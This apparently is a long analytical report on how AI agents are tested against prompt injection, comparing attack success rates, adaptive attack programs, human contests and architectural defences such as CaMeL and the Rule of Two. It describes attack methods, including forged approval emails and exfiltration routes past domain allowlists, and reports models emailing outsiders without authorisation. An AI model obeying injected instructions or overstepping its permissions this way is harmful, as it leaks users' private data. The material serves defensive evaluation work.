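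AI developers also test up to a limit, but most of the limits they publish are numbers of attempts. The most detailed published figures are for Anthropic's models and come largely from tests with the security firm Gray Swan.

The November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show why readers need to know the test setting as well as the number of attempts allowed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported an attack success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong injections. VentureBeat gave the same percentages but attributed them to coding environments, where Gray Swan's automated platform, Shade, adapted its attacks over campaigns of 200 attempts. VentureBeat also reported a rate of 0% for Opus 4.5 in computer use. For the next model, Opus 4.6, it reported the reverse, with 0%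 in coding and high rates in a graphical interface. It seems likelier that somebody attached the Opus 4.5 figures to the wrong test than that the two models had opposite weaknesses.

| Model | Test | Success rate, by number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Disputed: a general benchmark or coding | 4.7% at 1; 33.6% at 10; 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% at 200 |
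| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% at 1; 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 57.1% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% at 1; 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% at 1; 2.0% at 15 |

Only the last two rows of the table share a test, so the table as a whole is not a record of progress. TechFeed reported that Anthropic built the newer benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing, to replace one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. On the test that the last two rows share, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts, hardly better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to the comparison that Schneier quotes.

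The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It therefore looks like a fixed attack suite that doesn't test against adaptive attackers, unless Gray Swan also rewrote the attacks for each model.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be a simple share of scenarios broken, because breaking just one of the 28 would give 3.6%. The testers may have averaged over many different draws of 15 attempts. Or they may have given each attack 15 tries and counted the attacks that worked at least once, in which case 2.0% would be about 23 attacks out of 1,130. The difference matters because, in the second case, an attacker who had the whole collection could practise on a private copy of the agent, find those 23, and ignore the rest.

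Whichever it is, 15 attempts is very little work. Damianakis and Psounis needed about 0.6 seconds of processor time per attempt, so 15 attempts would take nine seconds and 200 would take two minutes. At that rate, a laboratory could make about 1.2 million attempts in the working hours of a 25-day evaluation. They attacked a fairly small open model, and a large commercial one would be slower and cost money for each attempt, but a laboratory could still make far more than 15 or 200.

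The small budget can still be useful. If the developer can block a sender after a few suspicious messages, an outsider may get only 15 attempts against one user. The figure then describes the last stage of an attack, when the attacker has prepared what she can and starts sending. A release rule would have to limit preparation time separately, because the figure doesn't cover it.

Google describes a different routine. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers how Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, tests its Gemini models against instructions planted in data that their tools fetch. For its office products, Google takes what it calls a continuous approach. Teams of specialists simulate attacks, and the company collects new techniques through internal and external programmes. Testing after release partly removes the deadline, because testers can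 use techniques that nobody knew on release day. But somebody still has to decide before release that the testing so far is enough.

A success rate can settle that decision only if the developer has said which rate would be too high. The passage about Opus 5 that Schneier quotes ranks the model against its predecessors and competitors, but gives no rate above which Anthropic would have held it back. The ranking helps customers choose between models, but even the most robust model on the list may be too easy to attack for the coding agent with deployment credentials. Although CSPN's search is limited, it can fail a product even when rival products are worse.

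### The tester's budget and the attacker's

An attacker has no reason to stop after 25 days just because the laboratory did. ANSSI and BSI write that the time budget is consistent with the strength of the expected attacker, but they explain the laboratory and certification body's choice of number by referring to the product's complexity and range of features. ANSSI's own procedure refers to cost. A complicated product takes longer to examine, but that has little to do with how much effort an attacker would put into attacking it.

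How much an attacker will spend depends on how much she can gain. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory charges €1,500 a day, so that a standard evaluation of the email assistant costs €37,500. Suppose also that the assistant has 100,000 users and that a criminal can make €5 from each mailbox. An injection that works on every copy is then worth €500,000, so the criminal could spend 13 times as much as the developer and still make money. If the assistant gains users, the criminal can make more, but the developer's test stays the same size.

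The difference in time is just as large. A CSPN certificate lasts three years. One attacker working full time could put in roughly 660 days over that period, compared with the evaluators' 25. The attacker could also use a better search method published in the second year, after the evaluators had finished.

Defenders of time limits can answer that they never promised otherwise. ANSSI suspends certificates when new vulnerabilities turn up, and a developer can pay for another test every year. For the page summariser, a short test that removes the low-effort attacks may be enough, since the worst result of a successful injection is a misleading summary. I doubt a bank regulator would accept the same argument for the coding agent.

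According to a note in the standard itself (iTeh Standards edition), a fixed-time scheme is unlikely to be able to deal with attackers at the Moderate and High levels. Evaluators would probably need detailed documentation routinely to match such attackers. A developer who expects them can't make up for this by paying for a few more days of evaluation, at least not in France or Germany, where the limit is 60 days.

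### How much can informed testers make up?

The same note contains the best reply to the objection about time. Evaluators with detailed documentation may be able to match an attacker who has far longer, because they don't have to work out how the product is built or hide what they're doing. They can also ask the developer what a strange error message means. In 25 days they might cover what would take an outsider several months.

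Certifiers evidently expect evaluators to work faster when they are given help. EN 17640 allows a scheme to ask for extra information because it might speed up some of the work, and ANSSI lists access to source code among the reasons for changing the number of days. The leg-up in bank tests has the same purpose, with a few minutes of help replacing the weeks a patient attacker would spend. These examples don't show how large the gain is. For the email assistant under CSPN, it would have to be at least a factor of 1.7, which seems plausible for conventional software when the evaluators have the source code.

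Evaluators often lack the developer's source code and detailed documentation. In a CSPN evaluation, the developer has to hand over source code only when the evaluation method requires it, and EN 17640 advises schemes to keep additional documentation to a minimum. Sparing developers paperwork is one of the main purposes of fixed-time certification. Unfortunately, evaluators would need this material to use a short test as a substitute for a long attack.

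With agents, the kind of information testers get matters. An outsider might need weeks to learn how the program around the model works, while an informed tester can read the source code in a day or two. But the code, and even the model's weights, don't show her which sentence the model will obey. To find that out, she needs full transcripts of failed attempts, or a score that shows whether a change brought the attack closer to success. Google's automated attackers use such scores when they are available.

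The experiments by Damianakis and Psounis come closest to testing the value of feedback, but they don't settle it. On the open Qwen model, their attacker did far better with full transcripts and hundreds of attempts than with a single try, but because feedback and attempts increased together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Against the most robust model they tested, the transcripts and extra attempts made almost no difference, either because there were few weaknesses left to find or because the search method was poor at finding them. Measuring the value of feedback would require running the same attacker twice on the same model with the same number of attempts, once with the transcripts and once without.

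Good information also can't replace a variety of attackers. Two specialists who trained together are likely to try similar things, however much they know about the target. A popular assistant will face thousands of strangers, and only one of them needs to think of something the specialists missed. Splitting the 25 days among several people with different backgrounds would probably help more than giving the same two people another week.

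A developer who relies on a time-limited test should therefore give the testers the code, the transcripts and any scores the model can supply, and say in advance how much outside effort the test is supposed to represent. If the developer says, for example, that 25 days with this help count as 50 days for an outsider, another laboratory can check the claim by giving a second team 50 days without the help and seeing whether it finds anything the first team missed.

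## Testing against the strongest attacker available

When testers stop after 25 days, their result depends partly on when they chose to stop. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who study how attackers make trained models misbehave, object to any such limit because an attacker needs only one injection that works, and the testers might have found it on day 26. They want each defence tested by the strongest attacker anyone can assemble, with full knowledge of how the defence works and as much computing power as the attack can use.

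*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, in which Google DeepMind describes attacks on its own models, explains the reasoning with the example of a battery. The battery's average failure rate in ordinary use measures its safety. That average is of little use for judging its security, meaning how easily somebody could make it fail remotely, because an attacker will choose the conditions under which the battery is weakest.

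Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) take this position furthest in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They say they are studying whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, because attackers can get hold of such a cluster.

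Cryptographers limit how much attacker effort a cipher must withstand, but they set the limit beyond what current technology can supply. They can set it that high because some ciphers meet it. No comparable language model exists, and according to the DeepMind researchers, formal worst-case guarantees cover only small models in toy settings.

The record of past defences is the other argument against a cap on attacker effort. Image classifiers misread pictures that an attacker has changed very slightly, and researchers have published many defences against this at leading conferences. Other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, well-known attacks. Defences against poisoned training data and hidden backdoors have a similar history. A defence can look strong because its makers tested it only against attacks that were not adapted to it.

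An algorithm that uses little compute proved better at attacking image models than any person. Nasr and colleagues think language models are harder to test, because automated attacks on them are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better. A developer who runs a standard attack program against an email assistant and finds nothing has therefore learned less than an image researcher would from the same result.

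### What a fixed suite missed in Gemini

The DeepMind team ran tests on Gemini similar to Google's passport-number example. Private details could leak through an email or a calendar entry. Three programs wrote the injections and refined them by trying them on Gemini. TAP explores many variants and keeps the promising ones. Actor-Critic pairs a model that writes injections with one that criticises them. Beam Search adds random text fragments and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed.

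Each program produced fewer than 20 injections per setting, and the team reported only the best one, tested on conversations the program had not used to develop it. The results are therefore per-attempt success rates for the attacker's best injection. Reporting only the best injection resembles the certifiers' rule of basing the verdict on the easiest working attack. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make.

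DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of such attacks. On a fixed suite of 1,799 prompts, with injections written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate per attempt fell from 92% to 18%. The team then ran the three programs against Gemini 2.5 itself.

| Route for the private data | Attack program | Gemini 2.0, success per attempt | Gemini 2.5, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
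| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. But an attacker who wants the calendar data would use TAP, and its success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%. TAP also needed half as many queries to find its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.5 (2,160) as for Gemini 2.0 (4,320).

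An adaptive attack isn't always the strongest one. The team also tested the three programs against eight add-on defences, making 24 combinations. Attacks that adapted to the defence did at least as well as unadapted ones in 16 combinations and worse in the other eight, possibly because some defences gave the programs misleading feedback without stopping the attacks. A tester who wants the worst case has to run both kinds and keep the higher figure.

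### Twelve defences under heavier attack

Nasr and colleagues did the same to twelve defences that others had proposed, most of them with reported attack success rates near zero. For example, the MetaSecAlign paper had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the Data Sentinel paper had reported that its defence missed almost no attacks.

The team used attacks from four families:

- In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier injections and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
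- In the reinforcement learning attack, a model received a score for each try and the researchers updated its weights accordingly. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each target, or 160 tries.
- The gradient attack used the target's internals to choose changes in wording. In its original form this method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, 256,000 in all.
- More than 500 people entered a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

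The team ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Both rates are shares of scenarios. The last column excludes scenarios in which the attack never succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Broken by the stock injection | Broken within 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
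|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with special tokens | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 21 |
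| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The team attacked the other four defences with reinforcement learning. RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack, which the team used only on RPO, succeeded in 96%. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injections, failed every time, although the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker got past this check and switched the model to a different task, which the model then did with over 80% accuracy.

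MELON, which depends partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run, provides a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps a defense. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search broke 76% of scenarios without details of how MELON works and 95% with them. Secrecy protected about a fifth of the scenarios, but an attacker could remove that protection by reading the paper that describes the method.

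Most of the twelve defences are research prototypes. Spotlighting, RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign, PIGuard, Data Sentinel and MELON come from research papers, and prompt sandwiching is a technique any developer can copy. Companies released Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The team mostly attacked the defences one at a time and gave the search each filter's confidence score, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. A finished product with monitoring and account limits might withstand attacks for longer.

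The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the search broke 75% of scenarios without any defence and between 47% and 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. PIGuard got a better result with Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

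### People against the search program

Competitors in the human contest could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their text, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. Together they beat every challenge. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that the search program had also attempted, while the program broke 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them were trying and the program had one run per scenario. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the program did.

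The contest also shows that a defense's measured strength depends on what testers count. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it, so MELON cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of about 28. An advocate of unlimited testing would count only whether anyone ever succeeded, and by that measure MELON made no difference.

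This seems too harsh for an agent whose attackers can't practise privately, since the fall in the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4% could mean that the provider blocks most of them before they succeed. An attacker with her own copy of the agent can fail 250 times without being blocked, so the lower rate only delays her.

### OpenAI trains an attacker

By July 2026, OpenAI had trained a model specifically to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The training started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The paper calls it the largest documented safety training run.

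The attacker and a group of defending models train against one another through self-play. In each round, the training program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker, and where the attacker may put its text, such as the body of an email or one search result. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it reacts, and submits a final version. Automatic checks throw out attacks that alter something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. Both models learn from the result, so each faces a harder opponent in later rounds. The team used many defenders because, in early trials with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

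Wallace and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps an attacker. They gave the same attacking model the same number of queries, either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could learn from each reply. The attacker succeeded in more cases when it could learn from replies, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. The experiment used direct injections, which the user types, so the gain may differ for text planted in an email.

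To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

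OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, and people in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found people ahead nine months earlier, but they gave people credit for a scenario if any one of hundreds succeeded, while OpenAI's figure for people is probably an average over the attacks they wrote. Access to the target also explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could practise on GPT-5.1 first. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never tries.

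OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The invented attacker who subscribes to the email assistant and practises on her own copy takes the same route.

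Another test used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios where the attacker had to extract private data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each had three runs and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones. The two attackers would have looked equal in a test with a small budget, which supports the case against stopping early.

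### How GPT-5.6 held up

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The published results mix direct and indirect injections, and count either scenarios or attempts.

| Attack | Target | What OpenAI counted | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios | 84% |
| People, indirect injections | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios | 13% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injections | GPT-5.6 | Attempts | Below 4% |
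| GPT-Red, direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts | 0.05% |

The table does not show a fall from 84% to 4%, or to 0.05%. A rate of 4% per attempt might mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 25, or that they succeed about once in 25 tries in every scenario. The 0.05% concerns text typed by the user, so it doesn't describe the email assistant's problem. However, OpenAI measured the 4% without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

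GPT-5.6's results varied widely in other tests. None of the injections people wrote for the competition worked when the team replayed them. The team had trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks when tested on that stronger half and other held-back material. Some of the failures are grading errors, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

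OpenAI's own tests show a clear improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the outside results from Gray Swan that Schneier quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better. The test conditions differ, so this gap may mean little, but it is also what one would expect if GPT-5.6 had mainly learned to resist GPT-Red.

DeepMind's researchers used the same three attack programs to train Gemini 2.5 and to test it, which they acknowledge is a weakness. They say that any protection against unknown attacks is "unquantifiable". A developer that has trained a model against the strongest attacker it has needs a different attacker to measure how well the model resists attacks.

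### When may the tester stop?

According to Nasr and colleagues, a defence should withstand testers who try as hard as possible to break it. They add that no such test can prove a defence robust. This is a problem for a developer with a release date, because someone can always say that the testers should have tried harder.

In practice, every test has a cap on attacker effort, though readers have to look for it in an appendix when it isn't declared. Nasr and colleagues stopped their search at 800 queries, and GPT-Red also has a limited number of queries. Experimenters set these limits according to their patience or budget, whereas a release rule would base them on the expected attacker.

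An agent can still be vulnerable when further effort with one attack method brings no new successes, so a plateau is not enough reason to stop testing. The search program's success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but in the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, people succeeded wherever the program had failed.

Another problem is that every agent may fail the test. Participants broke all 13 models in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and they beat every challenge in the one that Nasr and colleagues ran. A rule that bans release after any successful attack would stop even the page summariser. It would also treat a model that attackers break in 0.5% of attempts the same as one they break in 8.5%.

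The strongest attacker available also depends on who is testing. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents independent laboratories from repeating the tests. A company the size of Cline could not train a similar attacker. If an agent only had to withstand the strongest attacker its developer could field, developers with weak attackers would pass most easily.

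A strong attack doesn't always need a large laboratory. DeepMind's successful injections cost less than $10, and Nasr and colleagues' search needed at most 800 queries per scenario. Public attack tools are also cheap to run, and a small developer could offer $20,000 in prizes for successful attacks. These attacks may be weaker than GPT-Red's, but they are closer to what most criminals can manage today.

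### Using the attacks without making them a pass mark

Defenders of unlimited testing can reply that it needn't decide whether an agent is released. Its purpose is to find weaknesses while the developer can still fix them, which it can do even though the search has no natural end. OpenAI uses GPT-Red this way, alongside human and outside testers, other safeguards and monitoring. An early version found a new type of direct injection that worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The same type of attack works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol after training. OpenAI also reported the vending machine's faults, and new safeguards for it are being tested.

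In a similar case in the DeepMind report, TAP's success rate on the calendar reached 94.6%. The team then added a warning to the prompt that told Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, and the rate fell to 6.2%. The researchers suspect that the warning works better in their simple test than it would against a more complicated attack, and it could also stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to. Even so, they probably would not have looked for a further defence if they had relied on the 18% from the fixed suite.

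The reply is convincing, but making it means giving up the claim that such testing can settle whether to release an agent. A developer who accepts it still needs an effort requirement. The sensible order is to attack the agent without a fixed limit during development, fix the weaknesses found, and then have people who took no part in that work test the finished agent against the requirement. If they reuse the attacks the developer trained on, the test will mostly measure how well the agent learned to resist those attacks.

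The unlimited attack can still inform the decision. If it keeps succeeding against the email assistant, the developer should assume that a determined outsider can make the model obey her, and examine what she could then do. For a related reason, Nasr and colleagues left out of their study defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any outside text. Because the plan was already settled, in most of the scenarios an injection could not have changed what the agent did, however long the attacker searched.

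## Limiting the agent instead of setting an effort level

The defences that Nasr and colleagues left out of their study can hold even when the model follows an injected instruction. Even a perfect injection can't steal private data from an agent that has none. System designers therefore assume that somebody will eventually take control of the model, and they choose the agent's permissions so that the damage stays tolerable. In their view, no test result for the model alone can justify serious permissions.

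### Why plan for a hijacked model?

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that 95% is a failing grade in web security. An attacker chooses her attacks deliberately and keeps trying until she finds one from the other 5%.

Even a much lower success rate can compromise many copies of an agent. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If an email assistant with 100,000 users failed at that rate, a criminal who sent one injection to each user would take over about 200 copies. If the assistant can't write to a new address without the user's approval, no compromised copy can email the criminal on its own, even if next year's injections work ten times as often.

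*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) adds a theoretical argument. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. A filter for hidden commands finds none. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, which the agent can't tell from the email.

Suppose the agent sees exactly the same thing when the approval is real as when an attacker has invented it. It must then act with the same probability *p* in both cases, so

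P(acts on the forged approval) + P(refuses the real approval) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. Training can move *p* up or down, but this lowers one error rate only by raising the other.

The proof is sound, but it applies only when such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that one exists for every agent, and they note that a reliable check on the approval would remove it. They expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but can't be proved mathematically.

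They also attacked an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 150 scenarios, the user had asked only for something like a summary, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. Emails written in advance succeeded in one scenario (0.67%). An attacking model that could revise its emails, with up to 45 tries per scenario, succeeded in 96.7%. It most often forged an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. When the researchers told it to use persuasion instead of forgery, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79% of scenarios against GPT-5.2, sometimes by ignoring the restriction.

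The 96.7% figure probably overstates the danger to a finished product. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, which told it to act without asking the user, and any email counted as a success, including a harmless confirmation.

Models also misjudge their permissions when nobody is attacking. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's message asked the agent to do a task the user had authorised and also to email an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 emailed the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside mail needed sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending these emails, but GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12% of scenarios. A program that held all outside mail until the user approved it would have caught those emails too.

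### Taking away one of three abilities

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow the attacker's instructions to collect the data and send it to them, so removing any one prevents the theft. According to Willison, vendors have fixed almost all the reported cases promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out rather than by making the model harder to fool.

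The trifecta concerns stolen data, whereas an attacker who controls the coding agent may prefer to run a command. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

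If an agent needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should check them in some other reliable way. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the one in this reference.

| Property restricted | How the developer restricts it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | The assistant runs without the user's real mailbox | Anything that draws on past mail |
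| C | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

Restricting C seems the least inconvenient option for most users. It also keeps working if a trusted sender forwards a stranger's text, which would defeat the restriction on A.

The page summariser easily satisfies the rule because it has only property A, but an attacker can still slant the summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address such lesser harms.

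The coding agent has all three properties. For an internal coding agent, Meta suggests filtering what the agent reads by author. That would be useless for an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers, but its developer could split the work between two agents. An agent without credentials would read each report and choose a label from a fixed list, and a second agent, with the credentials, would see only the label.

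A developer can easily get this classification wrong. Judging by its own permissions, Cline's agent lacked property B, but the files it shared with the release job gave it an indirect route to the publishing credentials. A developer applying the rule therefore has to trace everything an agent can reach through other programs, as well as check the agent's own permissions.

An agent can also change from one permitted pair to another. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can't switch back in the same session, because an injection it picked up while browsing may still be in its memory.

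### What governments advise

Public agencies have reached similar conclusions. In May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance's advice that organisations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. NSA (2026) lists excessive privileges among the main risks because they make a single compromise more damaging.

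Taken literally, this would allow only the page summariser among the three hypothetical agents, because a mailbox is sensitive and deployment credentials are critical. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends deploying agents in stages, with strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. In August it repeated the advice to individuals after an incident it linked to agents finding unintended shortcuts to their goals.

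The agencies don't present this as permanent. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD’s ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, they advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour, and to put containment and the ability to undo an agent's actions ahead of efficiency, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Meta also ties its rule to the current state of research. Both positions leave open the possibility that a good enough test could one day justify wider permissions.

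### Settling the plan before reading the mail

Removing an ability stops the agent from doing any task that needs all three. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system designed to make such tasks safer by keeping the user's instructions apart from everything else the agent reads. CaMeL uses two language models with an ordinary program between them.

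Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send the quarterly report to the person Dana names in her latest email.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches Dana's email, finds an address in it, fetches the report, and sends the report to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. When it fetches the email, it records where the text came from.
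3. A reading model, which has no tools, looks through the email and returns an address. Suppose an attacker controls Dana's account and has planted an instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages. Even if the reading model obeys, it can only return something in place of the address. The program contains no step that looks for those messages.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the developer's policy. The address came from an email and the report is private. The policy lets a private file go to a new address only if the user agrees, so the interpreter stops and asks.

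CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add an action the planning model never wrote, and that anything derived from outside text reaches a tool only if the policy allows it. The attacker's budget doesn't matter here because the interpreter never acts on the wording of outside text. Damianakis and Psounis therefore note that rewriting injections cannot test such a design.

The guarantee depends on the policy and on the interpreter having no faults. In the example, the attacker can still make the reading model return her address, and then only the policy and the user's attention can stop the agent from sending her the report. She can also put a false statement in an email and have it appear in a summary.

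CaMeL also has to make its plan before the agent reads the mail, so it is a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever Dana asks". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to isolation because an agent that acts on nothing it reads will ignore the department head's real approval as well as the forged one.

### Replaying successful injections against three defences

Most developers will use something less strict than CaMeL. Damianakis and Psounis tested three such defences. Progent controls the agent's privileges, DRIFT updates its rules and isolates injections, and ROPE enforces policies based on where data came from.

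The test used 351 AgentDojo scenarios in which the researchers' search program had already found a successful injection against the undefended Qwen model. They then ran the same model with each defence and replayed one successful injection per scenario, once and unchanged. The injection succeeded again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent (about 27), 2.6% with DRIFT (about 9) and 8.3% with ROPE (about 29).

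These rates are lower bounds on what the same search program could achieve. It wrote the injections for an agent with no defence and could not revise them for the defended one. An agent that resisted an attack on one run might also have failed on a second. DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 showed how large the gap between a fixed suite and an adaptive attacker can be.

The gap may be smaller here. According to Damianakis and Psounis, each of the three defences had held another adaptive attacker, AutoDojo, to a success rate below 10% on AgentDojo. Without any such defence, AutoDojo broke 62.2% of Qwen scenarios in the three parts of the benchmark it supports. But it was the weakest of the trained or adaptive attackers in that comparison when each used its main strategy, so a stronger one might succeed more often against these defences.

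The defences also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. An agent that used to complete 80 out of 100 tasks would then complete between 48 and 62. A developer could cut the attack success rate to zero by switching the agent off, so the attack success rate and the task completion rate should be considered together.

### Attackers can defeat the limits too

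A restriction on sending data out only works if the developer has found every way out. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes several products whose developers missed one:

- Salesforce let its agent's interface load images only from approved domains, but the registration of one domain had expired. Researchers bought it and received customer data there.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only a list of approved domains. One was Anthropic's own service, and the security firm PromptArmor made the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on it.
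- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. That sounds harmless, but opening such an email could load an image from an outside server and leak data in the process.
- Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user or a search had supplied, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. A researcher used the last exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer.

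In each case the attacker had to fool the model and also find a gap in a conventional control. The developer therefore still has to consider attacker effort, and must now ask how long it takes to find a gap in the list of approved destinations.

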